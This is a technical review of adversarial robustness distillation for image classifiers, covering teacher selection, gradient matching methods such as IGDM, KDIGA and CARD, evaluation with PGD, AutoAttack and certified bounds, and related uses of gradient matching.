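Introspective adversarial distillation (IAD) gives the teacher less weight where its predictions look unreliable. Changing the teacher made a difference of 8 to 12 points in robustness, far more than changing the method did. The gap wasn't visible in clean accuracy, which averaged 84.33% with the confident teacher and 85.10% with the uncertain one. The two teachers also differ in size and training data, so this table alone doesn't isolate the effect of entropy. Lee and Chung's wider comparison of public teachers provides stronger evidence, because the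 teachers' entropy on hard images correlated positively with their students' robustness, while the teachers' own AutoAttack accuracy correlated negatively.

### Implications for gradient matching

Lee and Chung's theory covers only the matching of outputs, but their experiments also include IGDM, which matches gradients. IGDM improved on AdaAD by 3.4 points with the confident teacher and by 0.65 with the uncertain one. It also reduced the late drop in robustness from 8.03 to 5.06 points, but did not eliminate it.

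The mathematical model suggests a reason, although Lee and Chung don't analyse this case. Neither teacher's output depends on the random noise, so both teachers' gradients are zero in the noise directions. A student that memorises noise has large gradients there. Penalising the difference between the teacher's and student's Jacobians would therefore counter the memorisation that output matching encourages, even with the bad teacher. The penalty could not make the student detect v, so their gradients would still differ in that direction.

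It is uncertain whether IGDM works this way, because it compares slopes only along the attack's direction. One test would be to add a gradient term to the synthetic experiment and measure how much noise the student memorises. Another would be to compare IGDM with its zero-difference version under the confident teacher, since flattening the student should also suppress memorised noise.

### Teachers of different strength

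Lee and colleagues' experiments with IGDM show the same dependence on the teacher. Besides LTD and BDM-AT, they used IKL-AT, a WideResNet trained with a modified KL loss, as a teacher. The next table gives AutoAttack accuracy for MobileNetV2 students on CIFAR-10 and ResNet18 students on CIFAR-100. Each pair of figures gives the accuracy of the base method alone, then with IGDM.

| Dataset and teacher | Teacher | ARD | AdaAD |
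|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LTD | 56.94 | 48.11 → 49.53 | 51.36 → 52.15 |
| CIFAR-10, BDM-AT | 67.31 | 44.02 → 45.06 | 46.56 → 48.34 |
| CIFAR-10, IKL-AT | 67.73 | 44.11 → 46.13 | 48.03 → 49.08 |
| CIFAR-100, LTD | 30.57 | 25.74 → 27.84 | 27.81 → 28.87 |
| CIFAR-100, BDM-AT | 38.83 | 24.77 → 28.79 | 28.06 → 30.32 |
| CIFAR-100, IKL-AT | 39.18 | 23.18 → 28.87 | 26.89 → 29.22 |

On CIFAR-10, the two strongest teachers were more than 10 points more robust than the LTD teacher, but their students were less robust than LTD's in every column. IGDM improved all of these students but did not close the gap. With AdaAD and the BDM-AT teacher, adding IGDM would have raised robustness by 1.8 points, while switching to the LTD teacher would have raised it by 4.8.

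On CIFAR-100, adding IGDM to ARD reversed the ranking of the three teachers for the ResNet18 student, and LTD went from best to worst. Matching the teacher's output differences evidently helped this student learn more from the stronger teachers. The smaller MobileNetV2 did not benefit in the same way. With ARD and IGDM, its AutoAttack accuracy was 27.59% when LTD was the teacher, 27.50% with BDM-AT and 26.48% with IKL-AT. The best teacher therefore depends on the student and the distillation loss.

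A student can match some teachers' input gradients more closely than others'. For a MobileNetV2 student trained with AdaAD on CIFAR-10, the average cosine similarity between its gradients and the teacher's was 0.777 with the LTD teacher but only 0.516 with the BDM-AT teacher. Adding IGDM, a loss term that encourages gradient agreement, raised the second figure only to 0.526, so such a term doesn't make every teacher easy to imitate.

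Lee and colleagues also compared methods using other CIFAR-100 teachers from RobustBench. IGDM did best with every teacher, including the weaker ones, where AdaAD had little advantage over older methods.

### Adapting the teacher or adding a second one

A different approach is to change the teacher to suit the student. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CARD*, do this with cyclic adversarial robustness distillation, which works in three stages:

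1. Distil the student from a robust teacher in the usual way.
2. Freeze the student and train the teacher for 20 epochs on the student's predictions.
3. Freeze the revised teacher and train the same student for another 30 epochs.

The second stage trains the teacher with two loss terms. For the first, the method alters each image slightly to lower the student's loss, then trains the teacher to match the student's improved prediction when given the original image. For the second, it searches for the perturbed image on which the teacher's prediction differs most from the student's prediction on the clean image, and trains the teacher to match that clean-image prediction on the perturbed image.

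The teacher may learn the student's mistakes. Li and colleagues prove that the teacher will still predict the correct class if the student's probability for that class exceeds that of every other class by at least m, and the KL divergence from the student's prediction to the teacher's is below m²/2. For a margin of 0.2, the divergence must be below 0.02. The result gives no guarantee on inputs the student misclassifies.

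The gains are small. With a WideResNet-34-10 teacher, one cycle changed AutoAttack accuracy as follows:

| Dataset and student | AdaAD | AdaAD with IGDM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 52.02 → 52.22 | 52.65 → 53.10 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 49.95 → 50.02 | 50.34 → 50.37 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 27.80 → 28.19 | 28.17 → 29.00 |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 | 25.55 → 26.40 | 27.44 → 27.74 |

With another teacher on CIFAR-10, the MobileNetV2 student trained with IGDM gained 0.49 points of robust accuracy but lost 1.68 points of clean accuracy. A second cycle changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.12 points. These comparisons don't separate the effect of the revised teacher from the effect of 30 more epochs of training. The differences between ready-made teachers are larger, so CARD is a refinement to try after choosing a good teacher.

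Adding a second teacher can instead improve clean accuracy. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a method that matches a robust teacher's intermediate features and outputs. It adds an ordinarily trained teacher to supply the target outputs for clean images, while the robust teacher supplies them for perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, this raised the student's clean accuracy from 83.25% to 84.08%, while its AutoAttack accuracy fell from 51.81% to 51.69%. When the student also matched the ordinary teacher's features, clean accuracy was 84.02% and AutoAttack accuracy was 51.89%.

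The second teacher was less useful for small students. Students below about a quarter of the robust teacher's size lost robustness faster with two teachers than with one. Takahashi and colleagues did not match input gradients. Anyone who adds a gradient term to a two-teacher method should probably take the gradients only from the robust teacher, because an ordinary teacher's outputs can change sharply under the perturbations the student has to resist.

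### A procedure for choosing a teacher

The evidence supports narrowing down the candidates with measurements and then letting the intended student decide.

1. **Check robustness at the radius needed.** Run AutoAttack on each candidate at the largest perturbation the student must withstand. Drop the teachers that fail there, but don't rank the rest by this score.
2. **Check local linearity.** Measure how well the first-order approximation predicts the change in the teacher's output along attack directions. A large error means that the gradient at an image is a poor guide to the teacher's behaviour nearby. A small error is not enough to recommend a teacher, since LTD and BDM-AT had equally small errors on CIFAR-100 under random noise but suited different methods.
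3. **Measure confidence on hard images.** Adversarially train the student's architecture once without a teacher, and collect the training images it misclassifies at its most robust epoch. Lee and Chung found that one such model is enough. Prefer teachers with high entropy on these images under a ten-step PGD attack. The first check has to come before this one, because a teacher that is uncertain about everything would also score well.
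4. **Make a short trial run.** Distil the intended student from the two or three best candidates with the planned loss, both with and without the gradient term. Shorten the whole learning-rate schedule instead of stopping a long one early, because robust overfitting appears late in training. Choose by robust accuracy on images held out from training, and record the gradient cosine and the drop from the best epoch to the last. If a candidate's student has a low cosine that the gradient term barely raises, or a large late drop, try another teacher before increasing the weight on the gradients.

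## Testing whether robustness was preserved

Showing that a student kept its teacher's robustness requires attacking both models at the same radius, checking that the attacks worked, comparing the models' answers, and repeating the training. Checking the attacks matters most for methods that train on input gradients, because PGD relies on the same gradients, and a student can learn gradients that make PGD fail without becoming harder to fool.

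### Defensive distillation

An early form of distillation appeared to make networks robust until researchers tested it with stronger attacks. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, trained a teacher at a high softmax temperature. They then trained a student with the same architecture on the teacher's softened probabilities, and set the temperature back to 1 when using the student. On handwritten digits, the success rate of their attack fell from about 95% to below 0.5%. But Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed attacks that succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks.

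The earlier attacks failed because of the temperature change. Suppose a student trained at temperature 100 learns probabilities of about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01. Its logits must be about 500, 200 and 0, a hundred times larger than at temperature 1. When the temperature returns to 1, the wrong classes' probabilities are about e⁻³⁰⁰ and e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which round to zero at 32-bit precision. The loss gradient weights each wrong class by its probability, so the gradient is also exactly zero and a PGD step doesn't change the image.

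The student is no more robust, because its logits also change a hundred times faster with the input. The same small perturbation still changes the prediction. Carlini and Wagner found such perturbations with their strongest attacks, which use differences between logits instead of probabilities.

KDIGA could cause the same problem, because it trains the loss gradient directly.

### The same attack for both models

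The tester should attack the teacher and student on the same test images with the same radius, measured on pixel values from 0 to 1. Many models rescale their inputs first, so the same radius applied after rescaling allows a different change to the original pixels. The tester should use separate held-out images to choose the training epoch, and use the test set only once.

PGD comes first because it takes little computation. Each restart begins at a different random point within the radius, and an image counts as correctly classified only if no restart causes a misclassification. If one restart succeeds on an image with probability 0.3, at least one of ten independent restarts succeeds with probability 0.97. Shao and colleagues used 40 steps on ImageNet and 20 on CIFAR-10, and Lee and colleagues used 20. Neither group mentions restarts.

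AutoAttack comes next. Croce and Hein combined four attacks that fail for different reasons:

| Attack | How it works |
|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | PGD that shortens its steps when progress stalls and returns to the best point so far |
| APGD with a logit ratio | The same search, with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits |
| FAB | Approximates the decision boundary by a flat surface and looks for the nearest point across it |
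| Square Attack | Tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, using only the model's outputs |

In its basic form, the loss for the second attack is

$$-\frac{f_y - \max_{k\neq y} f_k}{f_{(1)} - f_{(3)}}$$

where f₍₁₎ and f₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. It equals −0.6 for logits of 5, 2 and 0, and also for 500, 200 and 0, so the scaling that defeated the attacks on defensive distillation has no effect on it. The standard AutoAttack uses a version of this loss aimed at one wrong class at a time. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

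PGD can overestimate the benefit of gradient matching even for students trained on adversarial examples. With the IKL-AT teacher on CIFAR-10, adding IGDM to ARD training raised a ResNet18 student's accuracy under PGD by 5.0 points, from 49.36% to 54.37%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack rose by only 1.2 points, from 45.32% to 46.52%.

### Checks for gradient masking

Even AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples, so a tester should also look for signs that the attacks failed:

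- Accuracy must fall to zero as the radius grows. At a radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The model gives that grey image a single answer, so at most 10% of a balanced ten-class test set can survive. At a radius of 1, the attacker can replace the image with any other. If accuracy stays high, the attack isn't working.
- Gradient-free attacks must not beat gradient-based ones. AutoAttack's usual implementation runs Square Attack only on images that survived the other three, so this comparison needs a separate run on all the images.
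- PGD with many steps must not do worse than a single step, and its results should level off as the number of steps grows.
- Perturbations computed on the teacher must not fool the student more often than perturbations computed on the student itself.
- Few images should have a loss gradient of exactly zero.

Passing these checks does not prove that a student is robust. A failed check shows that the accuracy under that attack is too high.

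### KDIGA's ImageNet students under AutoAttack

Shao and colleagues ran PGD and AutoAttack on 1,000 ImageNet images. Each cell below gives percent accuracy under PGD, then under AutoAttack. The first two students learned from the robust ResNet50.

| Model | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, ResNet50 | 61.9 → 47.5 | 59.4 → 42.5 | 57.2 → 35.0 | 49.0 → 30.0 |
| ResNet18, KDIGA | 48.2 → 45.9 | 37.5 → 31.9 | 26.5 → 19.1 | 9.2 → 3.9 |
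| ViT-S/16, KDIGA | 65.3 → 65.3 | 50.4 → 32.6 | 33.5 → 13.4 | 11.1 → 1.1 |
| ViT-S/16, no teacher | 55.4 → 48.1 | 24.6 → 6.0 | 10.2 → 0.5 | 1.0 → 0.0 |
| Teacher, DeiT-S/16 | 48.9 → 0.4 | 17.6 → 0.0 | 7.1 → 0.0 | 1.1 → 0.0 |
| ResNet18, KDIGA, from DeiT-S/16 | 53.1 → 50.0 | 31.5 → 23.7 | 15.6 → 7.8 | 1.6 → 0.1 |

At a radius of 0.005, the vision transformer student's robust accuracy is 60% lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while the ResNet18's is 28% lower. For comparison, the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained BDM-AT teacher in the IGDM experiments falls by a relative 12% on CIFAR-100, from 44.24% to 38.83%. PGD therefore greatly overestimates the transformer's robustness.

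The choice of attack can also reverse the ranking. At 0.005, the transformer leads the ResNet18 by 7.0 points under PGD but trails it by 5.7 under AutoAttack. At 0.003, its lead shrinks from 12.9 points under PGD to 0.7 under AutoAttack.

With only 1,000 images, sampling error can affect such comparisons. For an accuracy p measured on n images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 33.5% accuracy, the standard error is 1.5 points, so the true accuracy could easily be 3 points higher or lower. The 0.7-point lead is too small to distinguish from chance, but the reversal at 0.005 is too large to be due to chance. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the standard error is at most 0.5 points.

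Distillation made the transformer more robust: under AutoAttack with a perturbation size of 0.005, its accuracy rose from 0.5% to 13.4%. However, the paper's text overstates the gain by using the ResNet18's figures as the transformer's starting point. For example, at a perturbation size of 0.001, the text reports a rise from 14.3% to 65.3%, but the table shows that the transformer started at 48.1%.

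Other figures in the table need rechecking. The ResNet50 teacher's four AutoAttack accuracies are all multiples of 2.5, although results on 1,000 images can fall on any multiple of 0.1. The teacher also loses 14.4 points at 0.001, far more than the 2.3 points its ResNet18 student loses. If the teacher's figures are too low, the students look closer to it than they are.

The DeiT-S/16 teacher's figures are even less consistent. At 0.001 it has 48.9% accuracy under PGD but 0.4% under AutoAttack. ViT-B/16, a similar transformer trained in the ordinary way, also has 48.9% under PGD but 39.8% under AutoAttack. The DeiT's clean accuracy also differs between the two results tables, with 77.7% in one and 80.1% in the other.

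Shao and colleagues use this DeiT as their example of a teacher whose student surpasses it under AutoAttack, with 50.0% accuracy against the teacher's 0.4%. If the DeiT's true accuracy is near ViT-B/16's, the student is still more accurate, but by about 10 points instead of 50. ViT-S/16 supports the general claim better, since it has 6.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.003 while its student has 25.0%.

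### Agreement with the teacher on perturbed images

A tester can check whether a student succeeds on the same images as its teacher by giving both models the same perturbed images and counting how often both are right, only the teacher is right, only the student is right, or both are wrong. For example, the teacher might be right on 60% of the images and the student on 50%. Both would then be right on 50% of the images if the student succeeds only where the teacher does, but on only 30% if their successes are independent.

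Testing whether the student kept the teacher's robustness requires two sets of perturbations, one computed on the teacher and one on the student. A student tested only on the teacher's perturbations could agree with the teacher on every image and still fail against attacks computed on the student itself.

The distance between the teacher's and student's outputs is a finer measure. Lee and colleagues calculated it on CIFAR-100 under 20-step attacks, using ResNet18 students of the BDM-AT teacher. Adding IGDM reduced the average distance from 0.285 to 0.153 with ARD and from 0.253 to 0.186 with AdaAD. The ARD and AdaAD distances aren't directly comparable because each method was tested with the attack used in its own training, and AdaAD's attack searches for the largest disagreement with the teacher.

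An output distance is also hard to interpret without the teacher's margin. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) gives a condition that connects the two. Suppose the teacher classifies the clean image correctly, with a margin of m between the logit of the correct class and the highest wrong logit. If each of the student's logits on the perturbed image is within m/2 of the teacher's logit for the same class on the clean image, the student classifies the perturbed image correctly. For a teacher with logits of 5, 2 and 0, the margin is 3, so each of the student's logits may differ by up to 1.5. This covers only the perturbation tested, since another one could move the student's logits further.

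The student may also need to withstand attacks it was not trained on. Lee and colleagues tested their students on a benchmark of six such attacks, such as recolouring an image or shifting its pixels. Adding IGDM raised accuracy from 14.91% to 17.36% with ARD and from 17.32% to 18.65% with AdaAD. They list no result for the teacher, so the test does not show how much of the teacher's robustness the students kept.

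### Repeated training runs

Measuring how much a result depends on the random starting weights and the order of the training images takes several complete training runs with different random seeds. Adding test images only reduces sampling error. Melis and colleagues trained three methods with three seeds each on CIFAR-10. Their own method reached 36.75 ± 0.07% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the others reached 35.67 ± 0.28% and 35.42 ± 0.30%. The spread differed by a factor of about four within this one experiment, so a tester can't assume a typical value. The KDIGA and IGDM papers report no repeated runs.

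The IGDM paper also has unexplained patterns in the ICLR version's table for ResNet18 students on CIFAR-100. Accuracy under the one-step FGSM attack exceeds accuracy under PGD by exactly 4.00 points in 22 of 30 rows, and accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack exceeds AutoAttack accuracy by exactly 1.20 or 2.00 points in seven rows. The tables for CIFAR-10 and SVHN show neither pattern. AutoAttack is the strongest test in the CIFAR-100 table and so the best one to rely on, but reruns by other researchers are more useful than any of the table's columns.

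Li and colleagues came closest to an independent rerun. Their CARD experiments started from AdaAD students trained with and without IGDM. Their teacher was a WideResNet-34-10, the same size as the LTD teacher in the IGDM paper. The table compares how many points IGDM added to AutoAttack accuracy.

| Dataset and student | IGDM paper, LTD teacher | CARD paper |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 1.23 | 0.63 |
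| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 1.06 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 | 2.62 | 1.89 |

IGDM helped in all four cases, but less than in the original experiments. KDIGA's ImageNet students appear to have no published rerun.

### Gradient distance and gradient cosine

Two further measurements show whether the training aligned the gradients at all. For N test images,

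$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|g_S(x_i)-g_T(x_i)\|_2, \qquad \mathrm{GC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{g_S(x_i)\cdot g_T(x_i)}{\|g_S(x_i)\|_2\,\|g_T(x_i)\|_2}$$

Gradient distance (GD) is 0 when the gradients match exactly. Gradient cosine (GC) is 1 when they point the same way, and close to 0 when their directions are unrelated in a space with as many dimensions as a CIFAR image. Lee and colleagues don't specify which input gradient they compare, but a report should, because loss gradients can match even when the logits' gradients don't.

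Neither the distance between the teacher's and student's gradients nor their cosine similarity is enough alone. If the teacher's gradient has length 0.1, the distance is 0.1 both for a completely flat student, whose gradient is zero, and for a student whose gradient has length 0.1 but is at an angle of 60 degrees to the teacher's. The cosine ignores length, so it can be 1 even when the student's gradient is three times as long as the teacher's.

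Lee and colleagues report that students are more robust when their gradients align better with the teacher's. Their CIFAR-100 table lists 11 ResNet18 students for the BDM-AT teacher. Across these students, the correlation with AutoAttack accuracy works out at 0.93 for gradient cosine and −0.94 for gradient distance. The best student, trained with AdaAD and IGDM, has a gradient cosine of 0.643, or an angle of about 50 degrees, so even its gradients are far from matching the teacher's.

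These correlations don't show that alignment caused the robustness. The students' training methods differed, and a method that teaches the student more about how the teacher behaves under attack can improve both alignment and robustness.

The relationship is weaker for MobileNetV2 students of the same teacher:

| Training method | Gradient distance | Gradient cosine | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
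| ARD | 0.137 | 0.445 | 24.33 |
| AdaAD | 0.118 | 0.497 | 23.80 |
| RSLAD | 0.121 | 0.490 | 26.18 |
| TRADES with IGDM | 0.097 | 0.469 | 22.05 |
| AdaAD with IGDM | 0.097 | 0.583 | 27.43 |
| RSLAD with IGDM | 0.101 | 0.560 | 29.32 |

AdaAD's student matches the teacher's gradients more closely than ARD's or RSLAD's by both measures, yet it is the least robust of the three. TRADES with IGDM and AdaAD with IGDM have the same gradient distance but differ by 5.4 points in robustness.

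Experiments that vary only the weight of one loss term give better evidence about cause. Direct gradient matching at its highest weight made an ARD student less robust, even though it reduced the gradient distance from 0.142 to 0.105, nearly as low as IGDM's 0.101. So a smaller distance is not enough to make a student robust. When IGDM was added to ARD, raising IGDM's weight from 0 to 20 increased the cosine from 0.439 to 0.523 and AutoAttack accuracy by 3.1 points. Raising it further to 280 increased the cosine to 0.589 but added only 0.7 points of accuracy. Alignment may help up to a point, though the weight also affects how much the student learns from the teacher's outputs.

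### Certified robustness

An attack can show that an image is vulnerable, but its failure doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists. A verifier can sometimes prove it. For an image x with label y, it tries to show that the correct class stays ahead everywhere within the radius:

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \min_{k \neq y}\big(f_y(x') - f_k(x')\big) > 0$$

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. The true robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the AutoAttack accuracy.

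Computing the minimum exactly can take impractically long, so verifiers start with approximations. Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries a range of possible values through each layer. If a layer multiplies its input by W and adds b, the centre μ and half-width r of the range become

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

The output range computed by interval bound propagation (IBP) always contains every possible output but can be far too wide. Suppose two units both equal x, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always zero, but IBP gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2 because it treats the two units as independent. When the bounds are too wide to determine whether the model is robust on an image, slower verifiers use tighter bounds and split the problem into smaller cases.

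Melis and colleagues combined adversarial distillation with this kind of bound in AD-CERT, published in June 2026. The student minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x)\,\|\,p_S(x+\delta)\big) + \alpha\,L_{IBP}$$

The first term is ARD's teacher term, and the second is the cross-entropy for the worst logits that the IBP bounds allow. The loss has no gradient-matching term. In the experiments, the teacher and student used the same seven-layer network, so the aim was to make the model's robustness provable rather than to shrink the model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

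| Dataset and radius | Teacher, clean | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, clean | Student, AutoAttack | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67 | 72.41 | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55 | 41.99 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78 | 33.16 | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 |

For perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the student's true robust accuracy is between 35.84% and 36.69%, a far narrower range than any attack alone could establish. But the student has lost almost 20 percentage points of clean accuracy.

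The paper lists the teachers' certified accuracy as about 0%, based on the first ten images. The verifier could not certify any of them within the limit of 1,000 seconds per image. If those ten are typical, the true certified accuracy could still be as high as about 26%. A timeout also doesn't mean an image is vulnerable.

AD-CERT's advantage over earlier methods is sometimes small. At 8/255, its three-seed average of 35.78% is 0.73 points above that of MTL-IBP, which uses no teacher and has a spread of ±0.90. SortNet, a network with a specialised design, reaches 40.39% at this radius. Certification is also slow, taking 3 days for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with about 7 hours for training.

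The same experiments provide recent evidence that matching a robust teacher's outputs on clean images alone doesn't transfer robustness. When Melis and colleagues trained a student this way on CIFAR-10, its AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 was 0.52%, compared with the teacher's 42.48%, although the two networks had the same architecture. Training the student's outputs on perturbed images to match the teacher's outputs on the clean versions gave 41.64%.

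The term "certified robustness" also appears in KDIGA's theory, but Shao and colleagues tested their student models only with attacks. No verifier has confirmed that a KDIGA student is as robust as its teacher.

### Attacks that transfer between teacher and student

Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. Gradient alignment should make this more likely. To first order, a perturbation δ raises the student's loss by g_S · δ. If an attacker limited to a fixed L2 length follows the teacher's loss gradient instead of the student's, this increase is the largest possible one multiplied by the cosine between the two gradients. At a cosine of 0.64, the attacker gets 64% of that maximum without access to the student.

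When the teacher is public, as the RobustBench models are, keeping the student's weights secret offers less protection, so the test should include perturbations computed on the teacher. If these often succeed, the student may share the teacher's weaknesses.

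## Gradient matching for explanations, object detection and language models

Researchers have also matched gradients for purposes other than adversarial robustness. Some want the student to rely on the same parts of an input as its teacher, and others want it to detect objects or classify text more accurately. They use different derivatives for different purposes, and few of them test the student under adversarial attack.

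| Use | Derivative | Property of interest | Main measurement | Adversarial attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attention maps | Loss with respect to pixels | Which pixels matter | Clean error | None |
| Class activation maps | Logit with respect to the last feature maps, read from the weights | Which image regions matter | Robust accuracy | AutoAttack |
| Less reliance on a few pixels | Correct-class logit with respect to pixels | How evenly the pixels matter | Error under noise and occlusion | AutoAttack |
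| Object detection | Detection loss with respect to feature maps | Which features matter | Detection accuracy | None |
| Text classification | Highest class probability with respect to word embeddings | Sensitivity to each word | Accuracy and word importance | None |

### Attention maps and explanations

An input gradient is a simple explanation of a classifier's answer because it shows which pixels the output is most sensitive to. A student can give the same answer as its teacher while relying on different pixels, and matching their gradients is one way to prevent this.

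Zagoruyko and Komodakis matched loss gradients for this purpose but measured only clean error, so their experiment doesn't show whether the student's explanations became more like the teacher's. In the same single-run comparison, a method without a teacher had a slightly lower error, 11.8% compared with 12.1% for gradient matching. That method penalised a network when its gradient for an image differed from the mirrored gradient for the mirror image.

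They tested gradient matching only on a small network without batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations using statistics from the current batch. They were unsure how these layers should behave during the second backpropagation. Attention maps built from activations avoid this difficulty, and matching them to a ResNet34 teacher's reduced a ResNet18's ImageNet error from 30.4% to 29.3%.

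Some later papers also use "attention" for quantities that contain no input gradient. The attention loss in *Model compression using knowledge distillation with integrated gradients* (2025) compares activations from the middle layers. In a vision transformer, attention is a table of weights that controls how much each image patch draws on the others. *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (2026) studies students that copy or learn these tables and finds that this doesn't always work. Matching the tables doesn't constrain how the student responds to changes in the pixels.

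Yin, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Distillation Based on Slack Matching and Attribution Region Alignment*, brought explanations into adversarial distillation. They compare class activation maps, which show the image regions that support a class:

$$\mathrm{CAM}(x) = \sum_k w_k\,A_k(x)$$

Here A_k is the k-th feature map of the last layer before classification, and w_k is the classifier's weight for it. If the network averages each feature map before classifying, w_k is also the derivative of the class's logit with respect to A_k, up to a constant. The method therefore obtains a gradient without an extra backward pass, but this gradient doesn't include how the features change with the pixels.

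The student learns to match the teacher's map on clean images and on images that an attack has perturbed to make the maps differ. Yin and colleagues also replace the KL divergence with a rank correlation, which compares the order of the classes instead of their exact probabilities. With exact ranks, a student with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would match a teacher with 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. This might help with the overconfident teachers that Lee and Chung later studied, because the student no longer has to copy their confidence.

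Yin and colleagues tested ResNet18 students of five CIFAR-10 teachers, whose AutoAttack accuracy ranged from 51.72% to 59.64%. They report that their method produces more robust small models than earlier methods do. However, besides adding the maps, it changes the output loss, the attack and the weighting of the training images, so comparing complete methods doesn't show how much the maps contribute.

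### Reducing reliance on a few pixels

Adversarial training can leave a model dependent on a small number of pixels, so that noise or a patch covering them causes an error. Chen, Dong and Xie (2023), in *Releasing Inequality Phenomena in $L_{\infty}$-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation*, use an ordinary, non-robust network as the teacher to correct this. The student minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p_S(x+\delta), y\big) - \lambda\,\cos\big(\nabla f_{S,y}(x),\, \nabla f_{T,y}(x)\big)$$

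The first term is standard adversarial training. The second rewards the student when the gradient of its correct-class logit points in the same direction as the teacher's on the clean image.

Comparing only the directions of the gradients is essential with this teacher, an ordinary network. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, its gradients were about 51 times as large as an adversarially trained network's, measured by the sum of absolute values. A student that copied their length would probably have lost its robustness.

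Chen and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the gradient is spread across pixels. It is 0 when every pixel has a gradient of the same size and approaches 1 when one pixel has the entire gradient. They also covered the most important parts of each image with up to ten patches. The table gives results for ResNet18 on ImageNet-100, with accuracy and error in percent and AutoAttack at 8/255.

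| Training | Gini | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Error, black patches | Error, white patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.544 | 87.32 | 0.00 | 17.59 | 13.71 |
| Adversarial | 0.933 | 70.74 | 33.28 | 32.31 | 40.76 |
| Gradient distillation, λ = 2 | 0.737 | 71.92 | 32.28 | 22.68 | 28.53 |
| Gradient distillation, λ = 4 | 0.694 | 72.18 | 31.20 | 18.01 | 24.23 |

The student became much less sensitive to occlusion and its clean accuracy rose slightly, but it lost one or two points of adversarial robustness. The improvement under noise was larger. The error rate fell from around 70% to around 10% with strong noise on the most important pixels, and from 53.19% to 32.08% under medium-strength impulse noise on a separate benchmark of corrupted photographs. All these error rates cover only images that every model in the comparison classified correctly in unaltered form.

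A linear model shows how noise resistance can improve without much effect on adversarial robustness. Suppose the score has slope w_i at pixel i, and independent noise with variance σ² affects k pixels. The average squared change in the score is

$$\sigma^2 \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i^2$$

If the slopes' absolute values add up to a fixed total C, the variance of the score change caused by noise is smallest when all k slopes are equal in size, at σ²C²/k, and largest when only one pixel has a nonzero slope, at σ²C². With 100 pixels and a total of 10, the noise typically moves the score by σ in the even case and by 10σ in the concentrated case. But an attacker who can change every pixel value by ε can move the score by 10ε in both cases, because the attacker's effect depends only on the total. On ImageNet-100, the student's total differed from that of a model trained with ordinary adversarial training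 by only about 3%.

The method worked less well on smaller images. On CIFAR-100 with λ = 4, AutoAttack accuracy fell from 24.61% to 22.43%, while the error under black patches fell only from 40.48% to 38.56%. On CIFAR-10, the extra term more than halved the total size of the gradient and could make the student less resistant to noise. Chen and colleagues suspect an even spread matters more when an image has many pixels.

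The student may not need a teacher for any of this. Penalizing the unevenness of its own gradients might give the same benefit, but the experiments don't include that control. They do include training with random patches cut out of the images. On ImageNet-100, this lowered the error under black patches to 21.17% but left the error under white patches at 39.94%, so gradient distillation protected more generally against occlusion. Gradient distillation also lengthened a training epoch from 13 to 18 minutes.

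### Object detection

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and labels them. Most of its feature maps describe background, so a student that copies all of them equally may learn a lot that doesn't help it detect objects. In *Gradient-Guided Knowledge Distillation for Object Detectors*, Lan and Tian (2023) use gradients to decide which features matter.

They differentiate the detection loss with respect to each feature map A_k, average the result over the map's W × H locations, and use it as a weight:

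$$w_k = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial L_{det}}{\partial A_{ijk}}, \qquad M = \mathrm{Norm}\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A_k\Big)\Big)$$

Norm rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, and the student learns to match the teacher's map M. The student's gradients can still differ from the teacher's, since different weights and features can produce the same map. The rescaling also removes information about how steep the loss is.

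The sign in the formula is questionable. Lan and Tian use the ReLU to keep only the positive values because they want features that help detection. But where the derivative of a loss is positive, a stronger activation increases the loss. Their explanation would suit the derivative of a detection score. The maps may still be useful targets, because both models compute them the same way.

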